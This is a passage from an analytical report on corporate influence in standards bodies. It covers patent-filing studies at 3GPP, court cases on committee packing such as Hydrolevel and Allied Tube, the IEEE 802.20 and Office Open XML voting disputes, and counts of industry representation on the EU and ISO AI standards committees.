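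Kang and Motohashi (2015), in *Essential intellectual property rights and inventors’ involvement in standardization*, looked at individuals because a company's general strength could explain both its involvement in standardisation and its patents. Building on their earlier paper, *Determinants of Essential Intellectual Property Rights for Wireless Communications Standards* (2012), they identified inventors who took part in standardisation and collected their patent applications. This helps to separate what the attendees contributed from what their employer could have done anyway. But companies choose whom to send, and they probably send the inventors whose work is closest to the standard. Those inventors' patents would be more likely to become essential even if the meetings had no effect.

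Meeting dates offer a partial way round this problem because they don't depend on the quality of any one company's patents. Byeongwoo Kang and Rudi Bekkers, whose work Baron and colleagues include in their review, matched the names of attendees with those of inventors. They studied the first 77 meetings on W-CDMA and its fourth-generation successor, LTE, over more than 12 years. The data cover 939 participants and more than 14,000 patents, including those of people who didn't attend. Companies filed the patents they later claimed as essential at a much higher rate during or just before meetings. A company's general strength does not explain this pattern, since a strong company could file good patents all year round.

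An inventor who presents an idea before filing may lose the right to patent it, so a careful company files before the meeting. The clustering of filings around meetings is good evidence that meetings affect when companies file, and many of the patent claims are therefore likely to be tied to committee work. It doesn't show that the committee would have adopted a different text if those inventors had not attended.

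Another study suggests that attendance comes before patents. Leiponen reports a preliminary result by Gandal, Gantman and Genesove that taking part in modem standards helped to predict later patenting, but not the reverse. This does not prove that participation causes patenting, because a company may start attending to prepare for research it has already planned.

Filing dates don't show whether late patents harm the public. Layne-Farrar describes the usual presumption that the key inventions exist by the time a standard is defined, so that later patents are mostly attempts to get a larger share of the royalties. But 3GPP keeps revising its specifications, and a later patent may cover a real improvement.

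### Who writes the papers and holds the posts

A small group of companies does most of the writing at 3GPP. MacTech's *Strategy Analytics infrastructure giants lead 5G standardization* (2020) reports a consultancy's count for Releases 15 and 16, the first two sets of 5G specifications. The 13 companies studied, out of more than 600 members, contributed over 78 per cent of the 5G papers and led 77 per cent of the work items and study items. They averaged about 160 times as many papers per company as the other members. The count dates from early 2020, before Release 16 was complete, and shares in current 6G work may differ.

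Exclusion is only one possible reason for this concentration. Leiponen concluded in 2005 that most 3GPP members did not join working groups to influence the outcome and probably joined to learn from the leading firms. If so, many of the 600 learned what they wanted to without writing anything.

Counts of papers also treat a corrected error and a major new feature as equal. Qualcomm (2017) made this objection and argued that the quality of contributions matters far more than their quantity. Qualcomm has an interest in how others measure leadership, but it is right about this weakness. The consultancy's study also measures the share of a company's papers that the groups approve, which ignores how many papers the company submits. If a large firm submits 1,000 papers, a small one submits ten, and the groups accept a fifth of each, their success rates are equal, but the large firm has placed 200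 papers in the standard and the small one two. A firm can also raise its rate by submitting only proposals that nobody will oppose.

Earlier researchers each coded their own data by hand, and only Simcoe's data were available online, so others could not easily compare or repeat the results. A database that Baron and colleagues assembled from thousands of documents in 3GPP's archives could help. It covers membership, attendance, contributions, change requests and specifications. Two of the database's three authors worked for Qualcomm, which has a stake in debates about essential patents, but rivals can check the coding against the source documents in the archives. A later article by Baron and Gupta, also titled *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, describes a version of the database that includes chairmanships and votes.

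Baron and Kanevskaia's point about dual allegiance also applies to 3GPP's chairs, and companies evidently value the posts. Nokia advertises that its experts chair some of 3GPP's most important working groups and serve as rapporteurs, who manage particular work items.

It is harder to show that a post brings influence. In Dokko and Rosenkopf's data, a firm held a chair or vice-chair in 7 per cent of the yearly observations, and this had no statistically significant effect on patent-bearing projects or editorships. The estimate for editorships was imprecise, but at face value it implies that holding a post more than doubles them. Firms with a chair also tended to be much better connected than others, so it is difficult to tell whether any influence comes from the post or from constant attendance.

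### Which results depend on patents

The findings on essential patents are the least likely to apply to AI safety rules. A clause that requires a vendor to test its hiring software by a written procedure earns nobody royalties, so companies have no reason to rush to file patents before the meeting. Companies also compete with one another for royalties, whereas vendors might all want to drop the testing clause.

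Half of Dokko and Rosenkopf's evidence depends on patents too. Their result for editorships does not, and editors of safety standards are also responsible for drafting the text. But that result comes from only three years of records, and holding an editorship doesn't prove that someone used the opportunity to shape the text.

Neither Weiss and Sirbu's findings on size and persistence nor Leiponen's on contributions and change requests rely on patents as a measure of success. The advantages they describe, more staff to write papers and allies who agree beforehand, could help a company in any committee. But patents gave telecom firms much of their reason to attend, so the effects may differ in size in AI safety committees even if their direction is the same. Alliances might matter more in safety work, where a single trade association could speak for most of the vendors.

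Influence on a safety standard would also be harder to trace, because no patent register records a test that a committee left out.

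## Court records and case histories: when committees were packed or misused

Lawsuits can fill some of the gaps that attendance lists and patent counts leave. A court can order a company to hand over internal memos and require its managers to testify under oath, so the record sometimes shows what a sponsor was trying to achieve. Two such American cases concern safety codes. Disputes over a wireless standard and a file format produced no comparable trial record, and the evidence on them is thinner.

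### A planted question about boilers

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode. The code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted, therefore required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court described how one manufacturer used its position in ASME against a competitor's version of this device.

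McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for decades. Its device used a floating bulb, while Hydrolevel, which entered the market in the mid-1960s, sold one with a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and can briefly dip below a probe, so Hydrolevel added a short time delay to avoid needless shutdowns. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had been an M&M customer for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

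John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted and interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for a boiler insurer controlled by ITT, a conglomerate that bought M&M within the year. James and other M&M officials met with Hardin, and the two men drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another M&M vice president sent it. ASME's staff followed routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer it without consulting the subcommittee as long as he called the answer "unofficial". A full-time ASME employee signed Hardin's reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

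The reply warned that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above the danger point. As the appeals court noted, this doesn't follow from the code. If the water can fall by a centimetre during the delay, an installer can mount the probe a centimetre higher. M&M nevertheless had its salesmen tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME's committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's troubles in July 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly, without finding out that James had helped write the original question. That emerged when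 he testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 1975, nearly four years after the letter. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME fought the case and lost. Five of the nine justices held that a standards body is liable for officers who appear to speak for it, even if they act only for their employers and the body gains nothing. A sixth justice agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The trial court had awarded more than $7 million, but the appeals court found this excessive and ordered a recalculation. ASME has since published its interpretations of the code, so that outsiders can spot mistakes.

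The most revealing document in the case is a November 1973 memo in which an M&M executive recommended keeping James on. The executive praised him for getting the committees that write codes to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", called this a planned strategy, and cited M&M's market share of over 70 per cent as proof that it had worked. The memo records intent, which Carpenter and Moss consider the hardest part of capture to prove. But the executive was making a case for a colleague and may have exaggerated what James achieved. M&M may have held its market share simply because its float was a good product.

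M&M gained from an official interpretation of the code, not a change to its wording, so a researcher comparing successive drafts would miss it. The court was also concerned with the damage to a competitor, and did not have to decide whether the letter made boilers more or less safe.

### A packed vote on electrical conduit

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which most American states adopt. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, proposed adding its flexible PVC tubing to the code's list of permitted conduits, the pipes that carry wires through walls and floors. Until then the code had favoured steel. PVC can give off toxic fumes in a fire. Steel producers, who stood to lose sales, opposed the change.

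An NFPA panel first rejected the tubing and then approved it in December 1979. The members at the next annual meeting had to confirm the decision. Anyone who had joined at least 30 days earlier could vote, and organisations could tell their representatives how to vote.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to enrol enough new members to win the vote. In a joint brief to the appeals court, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission listed among the undisputed facts that Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. Allied's own lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at the hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) that these people included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together the steel companies had 230 votes. According to the Court's opinion, group leaders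 used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The members rejected the tubing by 394 votes to 390.

Removing the recruits from the count shows how much they mattered, assuming that they all voted and that none would have come unpaid.

| | For the tubing | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 390 | 394 | 49.7% |
| Without Allied's 155 recruits | 390 | 239 | 62% |
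| Without all 230 steel votes | 390 | 164 | 70% |

The steel companies spent over $100,000 on the operation, according to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a summary for law students. That is about $435 a vote. It was cheap because only 784 of the NFPA's 31,500 members voted. A group equal to less than 1 per cent of the membership therefore cast nearly 30 per cent of the votes.

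Carlon appealed within the NFPA. According to Casebriefs, the board replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Carlon then asked for an interim amendment, which the board refused, partly because it still doubted the tubing's safety. The NFPA allowed the tubing in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

A jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples. The jury found that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal and that nobody had broken a specific rule, but that the steel companies had still "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could consider the spirit of the rules as well as their letter.

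The same judge then overturned the verdict. American companies may campaign together for a law that hurts their competitors, even by dishonest means, because antitrust law does not reach political activity. Allied argued that the electrical code becomes law almost automatically, so lobbying the NFPA was in effect lobbying the government. The appeals court disagreed and restored the verdict. The Supreme Court upheld its decision seven to two, according to Ballotpedia's *ALLIED TUBE & CONDUIT CORP. v. INDIAN HEAD, INC. (1988)*. LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, another study aid, gives the holding that a company with an economic interest has no immunity when the harm flows directly from the private standard. Carlon had claimed damages only for sales it lost because buyers and inspectors relied on the code regardless of whether it was law, not for sales it lost because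 a state had written the code into law.

The hearing also showed how hard it is to say what Allied did wrong. Justice Scalia asked whether the companies could have taken a course in public speaking and argued their case together. Carlon's lawyer had no objection to that, or to a joint pamphlet, provided the information was correct. In its brief, the government likewise accepted that presenting accurate safety data against a competitor's product is generally lawful. A justice then asked about phoning every friendly steel maker who was already a member and urging them all to attend. The lawyer thought this would probably be acceptable too. So the offence was recruiting new voters rather than urging existing ones to attend, although both could produce the same result.

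This case has the best evidence of influence of the four, because the margin was four votes and Allied did not dispute the numbers. The evidence of harm to the public is much weaker. Both lower courts accepted that some scientific evidence supported a fire hazard, and Scalia pointed out that the jury had found the steel companies' belief in the danger to be genuine. The companies may have acted to protect their sales and still have been right about the danger in tall buildings.

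### Undisclosed employers in a wireless group

The IEEE's 802.20 working group was set up to write a standard for mobile broadband. Members voted as individuals, regardless of who paid them, so a company could gain votes by sponsoring more people. IEEE rules prohibited any one interest from dominating a group, but applying them required knowing who each participant worked for.

Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006) reports that Qualcomm submitted a proposal in October 2005 and that in January the IEEE's 802.20 working group narrowed its choice to a joint proposal from Qualcomm and the Japanese manufacturer Kyocera. An Intel engineer then alleged that 20 or more consultants in the group appeared to be voting improperly as a bloc. The joint proposal won majorities in March and May. Intel and Motorola appealed, complaining that the group had given their own drafts too little consideration.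 Qualcomm had a direct stake in the outcome because it owned the technology behind the proposed standard through its purchase of the company that developed it, according to Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE*.

In a letter on 5 May 2006, the IEEE's standards association told participants in the 802.20 group it was concerned that people's disclosures of their affiliations had been "materially incomplete" and that the group had become dominated (IEEE-SA, 2006). The chair of its Standards Board reported in *Update on IEEE 802.20* that the board had met in closed session on 8 June to discuss whether the group had followed the IEEE's principles (Mills, 2006). A week later the board suspended the group, according to *Invitation for submissions for consideration in the investigation of the IEEE 802.20* (IEEE-SA, 2006), which asked anyone with relevant facts to submit them. In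 a letter explaining the decision, IEEE-SA cited the unusual number of appeals, the bitterness in the group, and a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency and "possible 'dominance'".

That wording is cautious, and the facts are less certain than in the conduit case. Nobody testified under oath, and Fierce Network (2006) repeated an unattributed estimate that Qualcomm held between two-thirds and three-quarters of the votes. Qualcomm in turn accused Intel and Motorola of stalling because the new standard threatened WiMAX, the technology they backed. The charge was at least plausible, because a firm that gains from having no standard can outlast everyone else in the war of attrition described earlier.

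The IEEE took both accusations seriously. In September it announced that it would replace all of the group's officers, as Converge Digest reported, and give the group new balloting committees. It also had senior members with no stake in the dispute supervise the group. Under IEEE-SA's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006), these supervisors were to look for domination by anyone pushing a standard through and equally by anyone deliberately blocking one.

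Participants now had to declare who employed them and who backed that employer, and their answers would appear in the published minutes. Under the IEEE-SA instructions for the form, anyone who gave a false answer would lose their membership rights in the group. Some consultants' contracts forbade them to name their client. In a further notice, IEEE-SA (2006) told these consultants to get a waiver or give up their vote.

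In the resulting list, IEEE-SA's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation*, one consultant with his own firm declared an affiliation with Huawei, which the firm's name would not have revealed. At least two people from another consultancy named only the consultancy. That may have been the full truth, but a reader of the list can't tell. The group switched to one vote per organisation in 2007, as Murph reported that year in *Voting rules altered for IEEE 802.20 mobile broadband standard*.

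The IEEE approved an 802.20 standard in 2008, but operators were already choosing other technologies, and it never came into wide use. If Qualcomm did pack the group, it gained little from doing so. The standard was also delayed, which Qualcomm's opponents may have wanted.

### Twenty new members in Sweden

In JTC 21, countries cast the votes, so a company trying to pack the committee would have to work through the national bodies. The best-known attempt to pack a committee this way involved Office Open XML, the format for .docx files, which Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. Governments had begun to ask for documents in open standard formats, and the rival OpenDocument format had been an ISO standard since 2006. Microsoft needed the same status for its format to avoid losing public contracts.

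Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted Microsoft's format in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC by the fast track, in which national bodies vote on a finished text. The national bodies had five months, until 2 September 2007, to vote on about 6,000 pages. Approval required two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that take a full part in the joint committee for information technology) to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all national votes to be negative.

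A committee of the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) decided Sweden's position. Companies and public authorities could join by paying a fee and vote immediately. When the committee met on 27 August, about 20 companies had just joined, many of them that day and most of them business partners of Microsoft. Each paid roughly 17,000 kronor, then about $2,500. The committee voted for the format by 25 to 6, with three abstentions. If nearly all the new members voted yes, the older members were about evenly split, and the new members, who paid some $50,000 in total, turned a close vote into a large majority.

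*Computer Sweden*, a trade newspaper, then reported that a Microsoft employee had emailed partners asking them to join the committee and vote yes, and offering them marketing help in return. Microsoft confirmed that the email was real, called it one employee's mistake, and said it had quickly told the partners to disregard the offer.

SIS annulled the vote on 30 August because one participant had cast more than one vote. The rules allowed participants to join at the last minute and vote as a business partner wished. SIS had no time to hold another meeting before the deadline, so Sweden abstained.

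Something similar may have happened on the joint committee itself. In the months before the ballot, about ten countries upgraded to participating membership, and most of them then voted for the format. They were entitled to do so, and the ballot's publicity might have attracted them anyway. Microsoft's opponents also campaigned. IBM, which supported OpenDocument, lobbied national bodies to vote no, and Microsoft publicly complained.

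ISO announced in September that the format had failed on both counts. Only 53 per cent of the participating members had approved it, and 26 per cent of all national votes were negative. Critics had filed thousands of comments. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with about a thousand answers proposed by Ecma, and settled most of them in a single written ballot without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. This time 75 per cent of the participating members approved the format, and 14 per cent of all national votes were negative. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

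The Swedish recruits had no effect on the result, because Sweden's vote didn't count in 2007. The format passed in 2008 because countries such as Britain and Japan, which had voted no with detailed comments, switched their votes. Corrections to the text or lobbying may have persuaded them, and the vote totals don't show which. The Swedish case shows how cheaply a company could take over a national committee, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft won the standard that way.

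### What it takes for abuse to surface

In each of these disputes, a business competitor had a reason to complain. Hydrolevel and Carlon had lost sales, Intel and Motorola had invested in a competing technology, and IBM supported a competing format. Even so, the truth about the boiler letter came out through a newspaper article and a Senate hearing, after ASME's own investigation had cleared everyone. Rejected job applicants would have far less chance of learning how a committee had removed a testing clause. No competitor would tell them if all the vendors wanted the clause removed, which is more likely with safety standards than with compatibility standards.

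Such cases prove that sponsors can misuse a committee, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. In his dissent in the boiler case, Justice Powell noted that ASME answered between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about that code alone, and the dispute concerned one of them. In its brief in the conduit case, the government counted 32,000 standards from more than 420 private American organisations. A hundred known scandals, each involving one standard, would affect 0.3 per cent of them. The true share could be much higher, because a case enters the record only if someone notices the abuse, can afford to fight it and has some luck.

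The cases also suggest that looking for broken rules is a poor way to detect influence. ASME's procedures allowed Hardin to answer the letter alone. The NFPA let anyone vote after 30 days' membership, and SIS did not require even that. The double vote in Stockholm clearly broke a rule, and so would false declarations in the wireless group, but neither gave the sponsor its advantage. A body checking only for compliance would have cleared most of what happened, as the NFPA's board did.

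Paying an engineer to attend for five years isn't necessarily a milder form of packing. The steel recruits added nothing to the discussion and came only to vote. An engineer who finds a flaw in a proposed test may persuade people who are free to disagree, and everyone may benefit from the correction, whoever paid for the trip. The doubtful cases fall between these two, such as when a company has staff in four national delegations who are all competent and all take the same position. No court has had to decide whether that subverts a consensus.

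### Are industry-written safety rules lax?

Scandals are a biased sample, so it helps to look at standards with no accusations against them. Ross Cheit's *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) examines four hazards for which a private body and an American government agency had each written rules: dust explosions in grain elevators, fires from wood stoves, poisoning from unvented gas heaters, and fires aboard aircraft. If employer-sponsored committees always produced weak rules, the government's rules should have been stricter in all four cases.

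Grain elevator explosions killed more than 50 people in December 1977, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) eventually required operators to clean up dust in the most dangerous areas once it was an eighth of an inch deep. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) standard told operators to control dust but didn't say how deep it could get before they had to clean it up. Grain companies had a strong voice on the NFPA committee and would have had to pay for the cleaning. This is close to what economic theory predicts, which is that companies will share an interest in a cheap rule.

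For wood stoves, the private standard was stricter than the government's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) required little more than labels and instructions, chiefly on how far to keep a stove from the wall. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, set requirements for how the stove was built and tested how hot nearby surfaces became. It made its money by testing and certifying products, and its reputation depended on certified stoves not burning houses down. Building inspectors and insurers also looked for its label, so manufacturers had a reason to accept a demanding test.

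Both the CPSC and a private committee shaped the safety standards for gas heaters. The CPSC first proposed a ban, then required a sensor that shuts off the gas when oxygen runs low. It withdrew its rule once the private standard included the sensor. Manufacturers might not have accepted the sensor without the threat of a ban, but the agency regulated only that device and left the many other aspects of the heater's design to the private committee.

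Cheit attributes the differences partly to the pressures on agencies and private committees. An agency has to justify a rule to the courts and show that the benefits are worth the cost, which makes it slow to act and reluctant to revise. A private committee can update its text every few years without a lawsuit. Its members may also worry about product liability, since a jury may hold a manufacturer responsible for an injury that a better standard would have prevented. Many are engineers who take professional pride in safety. Those pressures are weaker where the main cost is daily cleaning by the operator, as in the grain elevators, than where a manufacturer can build the protection into the product and charge for it.

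Four pairs of private and government rules are too few to show how often private rules are stricter, and all four come from American industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Government rules are also not a neutral benchmark, because the same companies that sat on the private committees could lobby the agencies and sue them. A stricter rule is not always better either, since its cost may exceed the harm it prevents.

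Still, the wood stove case shows that a safety rule written by industry people can be strict. Manufacturers were pushed towards a demanding test by pressures from outside the committee, including a laboratory that depended on its reputation, insurers and inspectors who wanted its label, and the risk of being sued. In the grain elevator case, the companies writing the standard would also have had to pay for the cleaning, and the private rule was weaker than the public one.

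## Counts of who sits on AI standards committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint later led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, counted JTC 21's members and reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies held more than half the seats. JTC 21 then surveyed its members and, according to the European Commission, found that other groups made up the majority. Both results could be accurate, because much depends on how one classifies about two dozen consultants.

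### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* relies mainly on LinkedIn. Its researchers searched for variations of "JTC21", recorded people who said they were involved, and added others named in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. They found 143 people, including 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Companies and consultancies together make up 55 per cent of the total. The published breakdown leaves out 29 people, a fifth of the total, some of whom presumably work for public authorities or national standards bodies.

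More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. These 15 people are about a tenth of the 143 on the list, and the researchers also found up to 11 former employees of the same firms. The counts support the claim that companies are heavily represented, but they give weaker support to the claim that Big Tech dominates the committee, which rests more on interviews.

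JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, led by ETUC, launched its questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, more than half of JTC 21's experts were academics, independents or people from public authorities and civil society. It gave no response rate or separate figure for any of these groups. About a year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants", while noting that no official figures existed.

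Outsiders can't check the newer claim. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the task group circulated the survey results internally in August and planned a public summary for the next issue, but that issue had none. In December ETUC listed the survey's topics, including members' countries, interests and time commitments, but gave no figures.

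### Where the consultants belong

Corporate Europe Observatory's own data show a majority for industry only if most of the consultants count as industry.

| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Industry | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All counted with companies | 78 of 143 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Half counted with companies | 66 of 143 (46%) | 77 (54%) |
| Left out | 54 of 119 (45%) | 65 (55%) |
| All counted as independents | 54 of 143 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

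Industry has a majority of the 143 people if at least 18 of the 24 consultants speak for companies. But the Commission's majority includes "independents", a label that a self-employed consultant could reasonably choose. If the 29 people outside the breakdown all work for public authorities or for themselves, they and the people from academia and civil society total 65, seven short of a majority. The same 143 people would then match the Commission's result if seven consultants described themselves as independent.

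Nobody outside the committee can establish whom its consultants represent, because they don't have to disclose their clients publicly. Corporate Europe Observatory found several people each from Deloitte and Ernst & Young but could not identify their clients. Some of its sources, who are anonymous, suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Their accounts don't show how common the practice is.

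A consultant may also attend without a client, to learn the rules and sell advice on them later. This commercial interest may differ from a vendor's, because a complicated standard costs the vendor money but brings the consultant business. Readers of a count can't see that difference if both are classed as industry, or see any commercial interest if the consultant is classed as independent.

Ernst & Young could have had a further conflict of interest, because the Commission had used the firm to assess earlier draft standards. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

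### People missing from the counts

The size of the committee is uncertain too. In January 2025 the Commission put the number of registered members at more than 200. On its AI page, CEN-CENELEC counts over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, but in July 2025 it reported that JTC 21 drew on over 1,000. The last figure probably includes people who sit only on national mirror committees, though the announcement doesn't explain it.

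If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the LinkedIn search missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies could then make up anywhere from 39 per cent of members, if none of the 57 came from them, to 68 per cent, if all did. With 300 members the range widens to between 26 and 78 per cent, so the search alone can't establish who has the majority.

Some kinds of committee member seem likely to report their membership more readily than others, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect this. Consultants can win clients by advertising their committee work on LinkedIn, whereas civil servants have little to gain from it. Company employees are harder to predict, since some firms boast about their standards work and others may prefer their staff to keep quiet.

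The questionnaire has a similar problem, because people who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose JTC 21 has 300 members, of whom 165, or 55 per cent, come from companies and consultancies. If 40 per cent of them reply, and 60 per cent of the other 135 members do, the task group receives 66 answers from industry and 81 from everyone else. Even if every answer is true, industry makes up only 45 per cent of the respondents.

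The task group probably did not slant the survey in this direction on purpose. ETUC leads it and ANEC supplies the co-chair, and both would have a stronger case for more funding if the survey found few outsiders. Some of the difference between the two counts may also reflect a real change in membership, since the Commission had been urging public authorities to join and paying for experts from civil society, academia and small firms.

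### Why affiliations are not public

CEN-CENELEC's platform records which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. In its 2025 response, the Commission said the public cannot see the list of members or the minutes because of data protection and copyright. It added that anyone can register with a national body and ask to take part. A journalist who joined this way would see the names, but the code of conduct would restrict what they could reveal.

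When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations under the EU's access-to-documents law, the Commission answered in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them. The Commission therefore had no independent record to check the survey's results against before passing them to the Ombudsman, who has since urged it to press for more openness.

Data protection is a reasonable ground for withholding experts' names if they haven't consented to publication, but a poor one for withholding totals. A table showing 90 members from companies and 30 from universities, for example, would not identify anyone or contain copyrighted text from a draft.

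Some national bodies publish more. The Bureau of Indian Standards' October 2024 *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* names India's experts on the international committee and their employers, and marks one expert as taking part "In Personal Capacity". Employers' names would show whether several experts worked for the same firm, but would not reveal a consultant's client.

### The national committees

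Seats on the national mirror committees may matter more than seats on JTC 21's working groups, because national bodies cast the votes. A few of them publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three such lists, and Kroet gives the industry percentages in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

| National committee | Members listed | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
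|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | 50% | About 20% | 2 people (2%) |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the list |

These lists are better evidence than the LinkedIn search, because the national bodies compiled them and other researchers can repeat the counts. They are also consistent, with industry holding about half the seats in each country and civil society very few. But they cover only three of CEN-CENELEC's 34 national members, and bodies that publish their lists may not be typical of the rest.

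In Britain, about a quarter of the committee came from large corporations or multinationals, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft and Meta. Several of these firms also had people on the French committee. A company with offices in both countries can join both national bodies and try to influence both countries' votes.

In slides that CEN-CENELEC (2026) published from a January event for committee officers, the union federation ETUC noted that votes run through the national bodies. Matching this would take 34 experts, one for each member, which ETUC said it doesn't have. At the €41,500 a year estimated earlier for an expert who follows five standards, they would cost €1.4 million, almost four times ETUC's average EU grant. Even at the low estimate of €17,500 each, they would cost €595,000, more than one and a half times the grant. National trade unions can send their own people,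 but they have to find the money.

When Corporate Europe Observatory did its research, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. This puts a Microsoft employee in the room whenever one of those delegations has to explain or interpret its position. It doesn't give Microsoft three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed.

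### Chairs, convenors and editors

The leadership of SC 42, the international committee, is more corporate than that of JTC 21. ISO lists Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. He already held the post when Corporate Europe Observatory described the chair as a vice president of Huawei's research and development arm. The Observatory also found convenors from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft.

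Some of those posts have since changed hands. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) thank two convenors who were leaving at the end of 2024 and record four appointments for 2025 to 2027:

- Marta Janczarski, for Ireland, to the group on foundational standards
- David Filip, for Ireland, to the group on trustworthiness
- Nobuhiro Hosokawa, for Japan, to the group on use cases and applications
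- Adam Leon Smith, for the United Kingdom, to the joint group on testing AI systems

The resolutions list each person's country but not their employer. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Janczarski works for Microsoft and edited ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI that the Commission later found unsuitable for Article 17. She also edited the same item for JTC 21. Filip worked for Huawei when Galvagna interviewed him in 2022. Smith chairs a group that promotes standards and certification for AI. According to AIQI Consortium's *Consortium Chair and Vice-Chair*, he is also deputy chair of the British national committee and has led four SC 42 projects as editor.

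At the same meeting SC 42 reappointed 25 project editors from 12 countries, including four each from Germany and Japan and one from the United States. A count by country can understate the part American interests play in the drafting, because nationality doesn't reliably indicate employer. Janczarski, for example, represents Ireland but works for an American company. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the seven international standards for which JTC 21's published progress list named an editor. Six of the editors came from companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. These standards are a small part of SC 42's programme, but JTC 21 may adopt the text their editors prepare.

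JTC 21's own posts are more mixed. Sebastian Hallensleben still chaired the committee in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Informa Connect's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, a speaker listing for September 2026, gives his job as Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. The biography underneath still describes him as head of the AI department at VDE, a German association of electrical engineers. A researcher could count him under industry or under professional associations, depending on which part of the listing they used.

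At least two of JTC 21's five working groups have had a convenor with EU funding through StandICT.eu. *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group* lists Patrick Bezombes, the convenor of Working Group 1, as a StandICT.eu fellow, and the programme also lists a fellow as convenor for EN 18286 in Working Group 2. Convenors with these grants can still have other clients.

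### Frontier developers and safety organisations

The two published counts of JTC 21 don't separate frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, from other firms, or AI safety organisations from other non-profits. The SC 42 resolutions group people only by country, and Corporate Europe Observatory's national figures don't cover the American committee, which would be the national committee for most frontier developers.

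Google, Microsoft and Amazon had people on JTC 21, and Meta was on the British committee. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it left most firms with a single representative unnamed, so this is weak evidence that the two companies were absent. They would also have less reason to attend than a vendor of hiring software, because JTC 21 writes standards for high-risk systems, while the main EU text on frontier models is the Code of Practice.

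About 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC reports that they included representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risks. SaferAI's representatives attended as members of national delegations, so a count by country would not show them as a safety group. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, attended under their own names.

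SC 42 has formal liaisons with 29 outside organisations. Three represent consumers, workers or civil society: Consumers International, ETUC and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The closest to AI safety organisations are probably the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Liaison status doesn't guarantee attendance. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's Sydney meeting in October 2025, so they reported on it from the documents.

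### Members and writers

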